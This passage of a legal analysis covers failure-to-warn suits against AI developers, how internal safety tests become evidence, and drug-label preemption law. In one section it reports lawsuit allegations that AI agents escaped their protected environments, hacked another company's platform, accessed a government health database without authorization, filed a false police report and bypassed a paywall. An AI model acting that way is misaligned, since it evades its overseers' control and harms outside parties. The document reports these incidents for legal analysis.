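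Later plaintiffs have made the same claim. *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), both from Tech Justice Law, a legal group that represents several of the families, plead failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence. State attorneys general have also sued, including eight on a single day in October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

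The most detailed warning claim is in the *Raine OpenAI First Amended Complaint*. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 after their son Adam, 16, died by suicide that April. They allege that OpenAI should have warned about the risk of becoming psychologically dependent on ChatGPT, exposure to harmful content, the limits of its safety features, and the special dangers to vulnerable minors.

The plaintiffs address each element of the claim. To show that OpenAI knew of the danger, they cite warnings from its safety team and outside experts, its moderation systems, and a remark by its chief executive, Sam Altman, that teenagers use ChatGPT as a therapist and "we haven't figured that out yet". They argue that the danger wasn't obvious because OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a helpful tool with built-in safeguards. On causation, they say a warning would have let them prevent or monitor Adam's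 use and would have made him more skeptical of the chatbot.

Two of the Raines' claims go beyond an ordinary product warning. They say OpenAI should have told users, families and regulators that ChatGPT's protections weaken during normal conversations, and should have announced that it had dropped a rule requiring ChatGPT to refuse to discuss suicide. OpenAI hadn't kept that change secret, since the Raines quote it from the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. But few parents would read such a document, and those who did wouldn't learn from it that the change mattered for their child.

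The other complaints vary in how specific they are. Tech Justice Law's *J. Irwin Amended OpenAI Complaint* (2025) alleges that OpenAI knew ChatGPT would cause depression and psychosis in some users and distributed it "without a single warning to consumers". A claim of no warning at all is simple to plead, but OpenAI can answer it by pointing to any warning it gave, however general.

### OpenAI's defenses

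OpenAI responded to the Raines' lawsuit in November 2025. It denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and pointed to risk factors from years before he used it. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI pushes back in teen suicide lawsuit*, the company also cited unauthorized use and its terms of service, which limit its liability and have users agree to use ChatGPT at their own risk and not to rely on its output as their sole source of truth.

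These terms are a boilerplate warning in a document that few people open. They could still be enough to protect OpenAI in a state like Florida, where a plaintiff who never read the warning may lose. The usual counterargument is that a company can't rely on a warning it put where nobody would see it.

Futurism reported that OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse" of the product, since its usage policies forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the very way OpenAI programmed it to behave, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. Misuse is a weak defense to a failure-to-warn claim if the maker could have foreseen it, and a company that writes a policy against a particular use has evidently thought of it. Explaining the danger may therefore serve a developer better against such a claim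 than forbidding the use.

OpenAI's best argument on adequacy is that ChatGPT itself gave warnings. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) summarizes OpenAI's statement that the chatbot directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. These messages appeared in the conversation and responded to what he had written, so they were far better placed than anything in the terms of service. But the Raines allege that such messages created a false impression of safety while the conversation continued. The number of messages could be evidence that OpenAI warned persistently, or that the warnings had stopped having any effect long before the hundredth. None of them reached his parents, who say OpenAI should have warned them.

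OpenAI may never have to argue that its warnings were adequate. It maintains that ChatGPT is a service, which could defeat the strict liability claims. AI companies may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from claims over content provided by others, as National Law Review notes. In a suit over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argued that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Causation is particularly difficult to prove in such a case, because a presumption that users heed warnings does little to help a plaintiff injured by a user who intended harm.

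### Soelberg and the position in December 2026

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Both estates sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his delusions. The mother's case is one of the coordinated suits in San Francisco, while the son's, *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*, is in federal court.

OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the son's case because of the state one, but he refused on April 13, 2026. His ruling was about which court should hear the dispute and didn't decide whether OpenAI had failed to warn anyone. One of his reasons, though, concerns the warning claim. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes him as writing that failure to warn depends on the defendants' knowledge of the risk, "actual or constructive", meaning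 what they knew or should have known. Seeborg added that the risk of Soelberg harming himself may differ from the risk of his harming his mother.

If other judges treat knowledge this way, an AI developer's duty to warn will depend on how narrowly they define each risk. Evidence that a developer knew its chatbot reinforced delusions might not prove it knew that some users would become violent. Plaintiffs will therefore want to describe the known risk more broadly than developers will. A developer whose internal tests report results for each type of harm will have clearer knowledge of each one, and therefore a clearer duty to disclose it.

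The state judge's February order barred further challenges to the complaints until a judge was assigned to run the coordinated cases. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman by December 1, 2026. No ruling on the warning claims was known in either the coordinated cases or *Lyons*. The main guide therefore remains *Garcia*, in which a warning claim survived a motion to dismiss before the parties settled.

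Charbel Habib, a recent plaintiff whose 15-year-old son died in April 2026, said that if his son had known there was a risk, "he wouldn't have touched it". Without a heeding presumption, California plaintiffs will need to prove such statements. OpenAI will probably answer that millions of people have read that ChatGPT makes mistakes and still use it.

### An adequate warning for a system that keeps changing

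Health advice shows how hard it is to say what an AI developer should have disclosed. A Florida pastor sued OpenAI in California in July 2026, alleging that dangerous and inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). A notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes would have been true, but he couldn't have used it to tell whether this answer was wrong.

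The developer may not know that either. In a 2025 passage quoted by National Law Review, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that developers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level" why a generative AI system makes the choices it does. But a company can measure how often a model fails, and on which kinds of question, without knowing why. It could then attach warnings only to the answers most likely to be wrong.

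An invented example shows why it might not. A chatbot answers 1,000 health questions and gets 50 dangerously wrong. Under one policy, every answer carries the same notice, and users check one answer in ten at random. Under the other, the developer flags 100 answers, including 40 of the wrong ones, and users check half of the flagged answers and none of the rest. Anyone who acts on a wrong answer without checking it is harmed.

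| | Same notice on every answer | Flags on 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers users check | 100 | 50 |
| Dangerous errors they catch | 5 | 20 |
| People harmed | 45 | 30 |
| Of these, people who saw no warning | 0 | 10 |

Flags prevent 15 more injuries than the general notice, with half the checking. But suppose courts accept the general notice as a defense in nine cases out of ten, always accept a specific flag, and always find for people who saw no warning. The developer then pays for an average of 4.5 injuries if it uses the notice and 10 if it uses flags, so the notice costs it less even though more people are injured. If courts accepted the notice only half the time, the developer would pay for 22.5 injuries under the notice and would prefer flags. The two policies cost it the same when courts accept the notice in about 78% of cases.

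A developer could also use both the general notice and the flags. The ten people with unflagged errors would then have seen the notice, and at the nine-in-ten rate the developer would pay for only one of them. This seems the natural choice as long as users still notice the flags. But the notice might carry less weight in court, because a plaintiff could argue that the missing flag made the answer look safe. Judges have considerable influence over what developers disclose, because the less weight they give to a notice that is the same for every answer, the more a developer gains by flagging the answers to doubt.

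Errors can also become more likely as a conversation goes on. After the Raines sued, an OpenAI spokesperson said that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become "less reliable in long interactions", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in Teen's Suicide* (2025). This is more useful than a general caution because users can learn from it when to be careful. But a statement to reporters does little for someone three hours into a conversation. An adequate warning would probably have to appear at that point, and for a child it might have to reach a parent too.

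Updates can also change where a system fails. A new version may handle drug interactions better and doses worse, so a user who has learned the old version's weaknesses will trust the new one too much on doses. A published error rate should therefore name the version and the date of the test. When an update makes an important category of answers less reliable, users have a good argument under section 10 that the developer should tell them, since it can do so immediately and at little expense. It is harder to say how the duty to test before sale applies to updates. If every update counts as a new product, the developer must repeat its tests each time, or a court may treat it as if it knew what they would have shown. No court has said how much testing is reasonable for a system that changes every few weeks and answers questions on any subject.

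Jacobs's approach would suit such a system better than a search for the perfect sentence. A court could ask whether the developer measured errors in the areas where people act on the answers, checked that users noticed and understood its warnings, and repeated this work after major updates. This would partly protect a developer that left out trivial warnings for good reasons. But better flags also expose the developer to a different claim. If it can tell that an answer is doubtful in time to flag it, a plaintiff can ask why the chatbot gave that answer at all. Under the Restatement, a warning doesn't excuse a maker that could reasonably have chosen a safer design.

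## How safety findings and public admissions become evidence in court

The error measurements that let a developer flag doubtful answers also leave a written record. An injured user's lawyers can demand that record in discovery and can quote anything the company has published.

### One finding, from test to trial

Suppose the company in the earlier example learns from a test in March that its chatbot misses one dangerous drug interaction in five. An engineer emails the result to her manager and recommends delaying the launch. The company launches in April anyway and advertises the chatbot as a reliable guide to medicines. In May, a user follows a wrong answer, collapses and sues.

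The test report predates the injury, so it proves that the company knew of the risk and that the harm was foreseeable. A test run in June wouldn't prove what the company knew in May, but it might help show what earlier testing would have found. The email identifies who knew and records a precaution the company rejected, and the decision to launch despite the email can support punitive damages. The advertisement gives the user a separate claim that the company misled consumers, and the test report shows that the company had reason to doubt its advertising.

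Publishing the result in the model card would let the company argue that it had warned users, but an injured user's lawyers could quote the card in the complaint, which would help the case survive a motion to dismiss before they had seen any company files. If the company kept the result to itself, many injured users would never learn enough to sue, but those who reached discovery could show a jury the result and evidence that the company had concealed it.

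Courts exclude many out-of-court statements as hearsay, but the federal rules treat employees' statements about their work as the company's own, so the engineer's email would normally be admissible. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant records, including emails like this one. If a judge finds that the company destroyed messages on purpose, the judge may tell jurors to assume they were unfavorable to the company. The company would not face this penalty if the engineer had never written the email.

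Some lawyers therefore advise employees to write less. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes guidance from FindLaw, a legal information site, warning that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a possible liability in a design may implicate the company "when a lawsuit arises".

In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a company's own safety tests hurt its defense. Ford's crash tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank was vulnerable in rear-end collisions. After a fire killed a Pinto's driver and badly burned her 13-year-old passenger, a jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut that to $3.5 million, and a California appeals court upheld the reduced award. The appeals court put most weight on Ford's decision to delay an inexpensive fix despite knowing of the danger.

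### What a lawyer's involvement protects

Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers if their purpose was to get legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court applied the privilege to ordinary employees who answer questions from the company's lawyers, but said it protects only the communication, not the underlying facts. Suppose an engineer writes an email about a business decision and reports that a chatbot missed one interaction in five in a test. She can refuse to reveal what she told the company's lawyer about the test, but she can't refuse to testify about the result. Copying a lawyer on the email wouldn't protect it either, because she wrote it to discuss a business decision rather than to get legal advice.

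A related rule protects work product, the material that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. It gives little protection to tests that the company would have run anyway. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on its data breach. The bank's outside lawyers had arranged the work, but the court found that the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons. An AI developer's report on an incident could be unprotected for the same reason, since the developer needs to know what went wrong in order to repair the model.

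Secrecy also has drawbacks for a careful company. To tell a jury how thoroughly it tested, the company generally has to disclose the tests, because courts don't let a party rely on the favorable parts of a confidential file and withhold the rest. And when lawyers won't let engineers circulate a report, the engineers can't learn much from it.

Lawyers may have more influence over what a company studies than over what it can later withhold. Jason Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, told the US Senate in written answers that Meta's lawyers reviewed all research on sensitive subjects, including harm to children, from its development to the sharing of findings. Meta disputes that lawyers could approve or reject projects, and says they never edit results.

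In the federal litigation over social media addiction, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected Meta's request for a broad privilege ruling on Sattizahn's testimony, according to the Daily Journal. But she questioned its relevance, because he had studied virtual reality and the plaintiffs were suing over social media. A state judge, Carolyn Kuhl, had restricted his testimony in another case. If Sattizahn's account is right, the greater loss of evidence came earlier, when lawyers discouraged research that no privilege ruling can recover.

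### Repairs made after an injury

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 addresses the fear that fixing a product will be treated as an admission of fault. If a company takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the plaintiff can't use it to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. If the company in the example starts flagging doubtful drug answers in June, the user who collapsed in May can't argue that the new flags prove the old version was defective.

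The rule protects only repairs made after the plaintiff's injury, and a chatbot can injure different people at different times. If another company's app still runs the version without flags and harms a user in July, that user can cite the June repair as evidence. A plaintiff may also use a repair to contradict a witness, or to show that a precaution was feasible if the company denies that it was.

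Federal Rule of Evidence 407 protects companies that repair a product better than those that also explain why the repair was necessary, because many courts don't apply the rule to the investigation that led to the repair. For example, a release note that announces new warnings in a drug-interaction checker only describes a repair. If the note adds that the old version missed one interaction in five, it also reports a finding, and the company can't be confident that a judge will exclude it.

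States have their own rules on using later repairs as evidence. California bars them as proof of negligence, but its supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the bar doesn't apply to strict liability claims. The families suing OpenAI there could therefore try to support their strict liability claims with features it added later, such as the parental controls it introduced in September 2025. The *Ault* court thought a mass producer was unlikely to leave a product dangerous, and risk many more lawsuits, just to avoid creating evidence. That reasoning fits a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, at least for errors that are cheap to fix.

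### Lawsuits that quote the companies

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Their main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix, is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents, about products that were harmful. They also allege that OpenAI falsely described ChatGPT as trustworthy and reliable, citing examples that include dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice.

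The states use OpenAI's own admissions to contradict those claims. They cite what it acknowledged about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to argue that AI agents can commit computer crimes or act against their users' intentions. Iowa has a separate count on how OpenAI tested such agents. The states also cite whistleblowers to show that OpenAI should have known of the dangers. They treat its unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research as part of a façade, so a company may face liability for promising more safety work than it delivers.

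In November, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other advocacy groups asked a San Francisco court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with incidents in which AI agents acted without human control. The groups allege that in July hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their protected environments and hacked another company's platform, apparently a reference to the Hugging Face incident. They also list an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorized access to an Australian government health database, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and the bypassing of a paywall around Georgia's vote count data.

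Anthropic probably disclosed the Philadelphia incident itself. On October 9, it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had acted in unintended ways on real websites, including some run by government agencies. The news article that the groups cite for the false report appeared three days later. But Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable. OpenAI has acknowledged the Hugging Face incident, but it is unclear whether OpenAI or Hugging Face disclosed it first. For the other three incidents, the groups rely on press reports that don't make clear whether the companies volunteered the information.

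The groups also quote executives' warnings. Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimated about a 25% risk that the future of AI will go "really, really badly", and OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. The groups agree with these warnings and argue that the companies know they can't reliably control their systems.

They also quote the registration statement that Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, in which Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could underwrite. Securities law penalizes companies for leaving serious risks out of such filings, so a developer that omits them to avoid injury claims may face claims from investors instead.

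Neither set of allegations has gone to trial, but the November suit suggests that a company gains limited protection by staying silent when its competitors disclose. The groups are suing five companies, although the incidents in the suit's opening paragraph all involve systems from OpenAI or Anthropic.

### The price of overclaiming

OpenAI's admissions hurt the company more because it also advertised ChatGPT as safe. Florida had made a similar argument in June. Its Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) describes advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm, diagnoses mechanical problems and assists with health care. Florida objects that the advertisements don't disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. The complaint also quotes Altman's promotion of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket".

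Florida challenged these claims by citing an international study that found errors in about 45% of chatbots' answers about world events, so it didn't need OpenAI's internal tests. A company can't prevent such a suit by keeping its error rate private if outsiders can measure it, but it can reduce the risk by promising less.

Meta's recent losses show how expensive overclaiming can be. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law by failing to protect minors from sexual predators and by misleading the public about safety. The company must pay $375 million, according to the Harvard Gazette (2026). In October, a New Mexico judge imposed a $25 billion penalty for false statements about privacy, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. Olson (2026) notes in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* that Meta expects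 to win its appeal and that legal experts think the penalty will shrink.

A company can avoid this kind of liability without hiding anything if its advertising matches its test results. Consumer protection law thus encourages calibrated marketing claims. But a company that does no testing and makes no promises also avoids this liability.

### Internal research in *K.G.M. v. Meta*

In the New Mexico safety case, the jury punished Meta partly for misleading the public. In a Los Angeles suit, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. On March 25, 2026, the jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent, awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*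 (2026). Judge Kuhl denied requests for a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July.

The jury never considered strict liability. According to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, the court had thrown out K.G.M.'s product liability claims because it regarded social media platforms as services. Her case therefore rested on negligence, which made what the companies knew central. If the judge in the ChatGPT cases also decides that the software is a service, those plaintiffs will depend even more on OpenAI's internal records.

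NPR reported that K.G.M.'s lawyers showed jurors documents in which Mark Zuckerberg and other Meta executives described efforts to attract and keep children and teenagers. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both the Los Angeles and New Mexico trials, told CNBC that damning findings from Meta's research seemed to contradict the company's public image. Currier quotes the CNBC article on his copyright blog.

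Nobody can say how much the research contributed to the verdict, because juries don't explain their decisions. The documents about attracting children may have hurt Meta's case more, and Meta could have avoided writing those without canceling any safety study. The award is trivial for Meta, but thousands of similar suits are pending, and a thousand such verdicts would cost $6 billion.

According to the CNBC article, Meta began clamping down on its research teams a few years before the verdict, after the Facebook researcher Frances Haugen became a whistleblower. *Former researcher accuses Meta of suppressing findings, Tennessee jury hears* (Yuan, 2026) reports that another former researcher accused Meta in August 2026 of suppressing and interfering with internal studies. There is no public evidence that Meta or YouTube cut research because of the verdict. The timing of the clampdown suggests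 that Meta was first reacting to a leak, which neither privilege nor Rule 407 could have prevented.

The same CNBC article says OpenAI and Anthropic have invested heavily in studying their models' effects. But TechDefused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms* reports researcher Kate Blocker's warning that AI companies have focused on model behavior and left "a significant gap" in research on how chatbots affect children's development. Such research would be the closest equivalent to the Meta studies that plaintiffs used.

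### When a written record helps the company

Records can also help a defendant. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's liability by demonstrating reasonable care. A company can't demonstrate reasonable care by pointing to its competitors' neglect. The paper cites a 1932 decision that a tugboat's owner breached the duty of care by not equipping it with a working radio receiver, even though many tugs lacked one, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved.

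Kierans and colleagues also cite evidence from regulated industries. In nuclear power, researchers who consulted judges, attorneys and insurers found that good governance records can significantly reduce an operator's liability and make insurance easier to get. Aviation software developers must document their work throughout a product's life, which Kierans and colleagues say has helped innovation by making liability more predictable. But regulators require the aviation records, and US law caps liability for nuclear accidents, so neither industry shows what happens to a company that voluntarily discloses its failures and faces unlimited damages.

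*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) suggests that courts examine an AI system's safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. This would help a developer that had built and recorded serious safeguards.

Whether a record helps depends largely on what the company does next. In a hypothetical case, a chatbot has a flaw that will injure 100 users unless someone fixes it.

| What the developer does | Users injured | Cases it loses | Average award | Expected damages |
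|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never tests | 100 | 20% | $1 million | $20 million |
| Records the flaw and leaves it | 100 | 50% | $1.5 million | $75 million |
| Records the flaw and repairs it | 40 | 25% | $1 million | $10 million |

If the repair costs less than $10 million, the developer saves money by testing. If it costs $30 million, a developer that has found the flaw will still repair it, because its total cost would be $40 million with the repair and $75 million without it. But it would have paid only $20 million if it had never tested. Kierans and colleagues are therefore right about flaws that are cheap to repair, but the advice to avoid written records makes financial sense for expensive ones.

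Casper and colleagues want governments to require developers to document risk assessments, safety plans and incidents, and to let courts compare a defendant's documentation with that of its peers. This would make it more expensive for developers not to test. If those that never tested then lost 45% of their cases, they would pay $45 million, and finding and repairing the flaw would again be cheaper. Because the duty covers testing as well as disclosure, a firm couldn't avoid it by choosing not to test, as firms do in Polinsky and Shavell's model. Judges would still need to be able to distinguish serious tests from token ones.

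Casper and colleagues don't trust voluntary transparency, because companies can choose what to reveal. Their example is Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users after its announcement in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the technical and management decisions behind them.

### Keeping safety reports out of court

Rules in medicine and aviation encourage candor by limiting how others can use safety reports. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, US hospitals can send analyses of errors to specialist organizations, and plaintiffs generally can't obtain those analyses or use them in court. Patients can still get their medical records and question the staff. This protection doesn't cover records that a hospital keeps for other reasons. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), Florida's supreme court held that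 the Act didn't protect incident reports that state law required.

Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report dangerous situations to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration waives penalties for most unintentional violations for people who report. An injured passenger can still demand the airline's own records. A separate law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of damages suits, although plaintiffs can use its investigators' factual findings.

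Some researchers want similar protection for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop of 22 experts at which participants suggested safe harbors for people and companies that disclose a risk before a remedy exists. Without a safe harbor, Jackson and colleagues write, those who know of a risk may have strong reasons to suppress it. Participants also favored publishing general findings while sharing sensitive details only with trusted bodies. They were discussing catastrophic risks, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, where details could help an attacker. That concern hardly applies to publishing how often a model makes errors about drug interactions.

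*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents, similar to the rules for cyber incidents at public companies. It also proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, run a voluntary, anonymized database modeled on NASA's for aviation. Several of the contributors work for insurers, which need incident data to set prices. Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation because, by the proposal's figure, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. A detailed account of a failure could easily reveal whose model was involved.

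A medical-style privilege would also hurt plaintiffs more in AI cases than in medical ones. A patient's chart exists whether or not the hospital studies the error, but a chatbot's error rate is unknown until somebody tests it. If Congress made all such tests privileged, plaintiffs would lose some of their best evidence of what the developer knew. A narrower privilege could protect the developer's analysis of why a failure happened and how to prevent it, while leaving test results and chat logs open to discovery. Congress could also require developers to publish their test results and keep them current to qualify for the privilege, much as the proposed RISE Act would require updates to published documentation.

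Insurers might be able to share some lessons without a new privilege. Trout and colleagues point to the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data on medical malpractice and used it to improve practices, helping reduce deaths sharply. A defendant risks less by releasing the details of a finished case, although those details could still help someone with a similar claim. But AI companies would have to agree to share them.

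## Drug and device labels: who controls the wording and how warnings accumulate

US drug makers have faced failure-to-warn suits for decades, while the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved the text of their warnings. Their labels are therefore the best record of what a long-standing duty to warn produces. "Label" here means the prescribing information, which often fills dozens of pages. FDA's *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling* (2006) describes it as written for health care practitioners, because patients may use prescription drugs only under a practitioner's supervision.

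### How a risk gets onto a label

The company drafts the label and submits it with its trial results, and the FDA approves the final text. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), the evidence needed to include a risk depends on where in the label it goes.

| Part of the label | What belongs there | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed warning | The gravest risks, especially of death or serious injury, when FDA requires a box | Ordinarily clinical data, though serious toxicity in animals can be enough if there are none |
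| Contraindications | Situations in which the risk clearly outweighs any benefit | A known hazard, not a theoretical one |
| Warnings and precautions | Clinically significant reactions and other hazards | Reasonable evidence of a causal association, short of proof |
| Adverse reactions | Undesirable effects reasonably associated with the drug | Some basis to believe the drug caused them |

A company shouldn't list every headache a trial participant happened to have, but "some basis to believe" is a low threshold, and it applies to the longest list in the label.

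The same regulations require labels to disclose some uncertainty. For common adverse reactions in trials, the label must normally give the rate among patients who took the drug and the rate in a comparison group. If 12% of patients on a drug had headaches and so did 11% on a placebo, a doctor can see that the drug probably adds little to the risk. The pregnancy section must disclose any absence of human data.

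FDA's *Warnings and Precautions, Contraindications, and Boxed Warning Sections of Labeling* (2011), a nonbinding guidance, advises companies against words like "rare" and "infrequent" because they have no agreed meaning. It also advises against "use with caution" because doctors need to know what to do, such as lower the dose or monitor the patient more often. If a company expects a reaction because of the drug's chemistry but nobody has observed it, the label should generally acknowledge that the reaction is expected but unobserved. The guidance thus favors something close to calibrated statements and discourages boilerplate warnings.

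### How a label changes

Clinical trials miss many risks, so it matters who can update the label after approval and how fast. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, cites a study in which only half of newly discovered serious reactions appeared in a standard drug reference within seven years of the drug's approval.

Most changes to a drug's label need FDA's approval first. The main exception, called "changes being effected", is in *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* in the Code of Federal Regulations. It lets a company with newly acquired information add or strengthen a warning and start using the new label as soon as FDA receives notice of the change. FDA can still reject the change later.

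A company that learns its drug sometimes damages the liver can immediately add that to the full warnings section of the label. But it needs prior approval to change the parts that readers are most likely to see, which are the Highlights summary at the top and most of the Medication Guide, a patient leaflet that comes with some drugs.

The exception covers adding or strengthening a warning, but a company that has come to doubt a listed risk must still ask FDA before deleting or weakening the warning. So even without lawsuits, adding a warning would be easier than removing one.

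FDA (2008) clarified that a company may use this route only if it has new information and sufficient evidence that the drug causes the problem. Public Citizen objected in its *Letter on the Ability of Drug Companies to Add Safety Warnings* that companies would use the causation standard as an excuse to delay early warnings. It saw no reason to set the same threshold for permitting a warning as for requiring one. With a lower threshold for voluntary warnings, doctors would learn of some risks sooner, but a company worried about lawsuits could also add warnings about risks that turn out not to exist.

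Since 2007, FDA has also been able to order safety changes to a drug's label. DIA Global Forum's *Around the Globe* describes how FDA used this power on opioid painkillers after new data highlighted the lack of evidence that they work long term.

### Suing the maker of a prescription drug

If FDA has approved a label, a company can argue that federal law preempts, or overrides, state law, so a state jury can't find the label inadequate. Congress has expressly preempted some state requirements for medical devices and pesticides, but not for prescription drugs. Drug makers therefore have to argue that a state-law duty conflicts with federal law, usually because they couldn't obey both.

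In 2000, a clinician in Vermont injected the musician Diana Levine with Phenergan, Wyeth's nausea drug. The drug entered an artery, she developed gangrene, and surgeons amputated her forearm. The label already warned of gangrene and amputation after injection into an artery. But according to FDA Law Blog, Levine argued that it should have told clinicians to give the drug through a drip, which mostly eliminates the risk, and a jury awarded her about $7.4 million.

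In *Wyeth v Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court rejected Wyeth's argument that it couldn't have changed its drug's label without FDA approval. Wyeth could have strengthened the warning on its own, and no evidence showed that the FDA would have refused the change. The decision gives makers of brand-name drugs a strong reason to add warnings as evidence comes in. It also shows that a truthful warning may not be enough if it names a danger without explaining how to avoid it.

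*PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) came out the other way because the drug was generic. Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy had taken generic metoclopramide, a stomach drug, and developed a severe movement disorder. Federal law requires a generic drug to carry the same label as its brand-name equivalent, so the generic makers could use the "changes being effected" route only to copy the brand's changes. They could have asked FDA to revise everyone's label, and the dissenting justices thought they should have. The majority ruled for the makers because they could not have changed the warning on their own. Justice Clarence Thomas conceded that the result would make little sense to the two women, who could have sued if their pharmacists had given them the brand-name drug.

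Karen Bartlett sued over a drug's design instead. She had taken generic sulindac, a painkiller, and suffered a skin reaction that left her severely scarred and nearly blind. A jury awarded her $21 million, but the Supreme Court threw out the award in *Mutual v. Bartlett* (2013). A generic maker can't change a drug's composition, so it could make the product safer only by strengthening the label, and *Mensing* had ruled that out. The Court also rejected the argument that the company could have obeyed both state and federal law by not selling the drug.

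*Who (if Anyone) Should be Liable for Injuries from Generic Drugs?* (Friedman and Wickelgren, 2017) states that these two decisions "essentially removed the threat of liability from generic drug manufacturers". Generics fill about nine in ten US prescriptions. Often no company has both the power and the incentive to update the label, because brand-name makers tend to leave the market once generics arrive. Zieve, testifying for Public Citizen, cited an industry figure that 45% of generics had no brand-name version on sale. FDA (2013) proposed letting generic makers temporarily strengthen warnings on their own, which would have exposed them to lawsuits again, but the agency withdrew the proposal in 2018.

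In *T.H. v. Novartis* (2017), the California Supreme Court held that a brand-name drug maker can be liable to people injured by the generic version, because it wrote the warning that the generic had to copy. Most states reject this theory because it makes a company pay for harm from products it didn't sell.

*Merck v. Albrecht* (2019) concerned how a brand-name maker can show that FDA would have refused a stronger warning. More than 500 patients claimed that Fosamax, an osteoporosis drug, had caused their thigh bones to break. Merck had proposed a warning about "stress fractures" in 2008, and FDA had turned it down. The patients said FDA had objected only to Merck's wording, which made severe fractures sound minor. The Supreme Court held that a judge, not a jury, decides the question, and that the company must show both that it fully informed FDA of the reasons for the warning and that FDA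 told the company it wouldn't approve that warning.

The *Albrecht* rule gives companies an unusually strong reason to be candid, at least with FDA, because a company that withholds a worrying study from the agency can't use the defense. But it also gives companies some reason to propose a badly worded warning so that they can later cite FDA's rejection in court. Judges can prevent this by checking that the warning FDA refused was the one the patients say they needed.

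### Devices and pesticides

Congress's preemption clause for medical devices bars state requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones. Its scope depends on how closely FDA reviewed the device. Lora Lohr's pacemaker had reached the market because FDA found it substantially equivalent to older devices. That kind of review averaged about 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for full premarket approval. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let her sue because FDA had neither decided that this pacemaker was safe nor specified what its warnings should be.

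Charles Riegel was injured in 1996 when his doctor inflated a balloon catheter beyond the pressure limit on its label and it burst in his artery. The FDA had given the catheter full premarket approval. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this approval imposed federal requirements specific to the catheter, so a state couldn't demand a different design or label. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the federal requirements.

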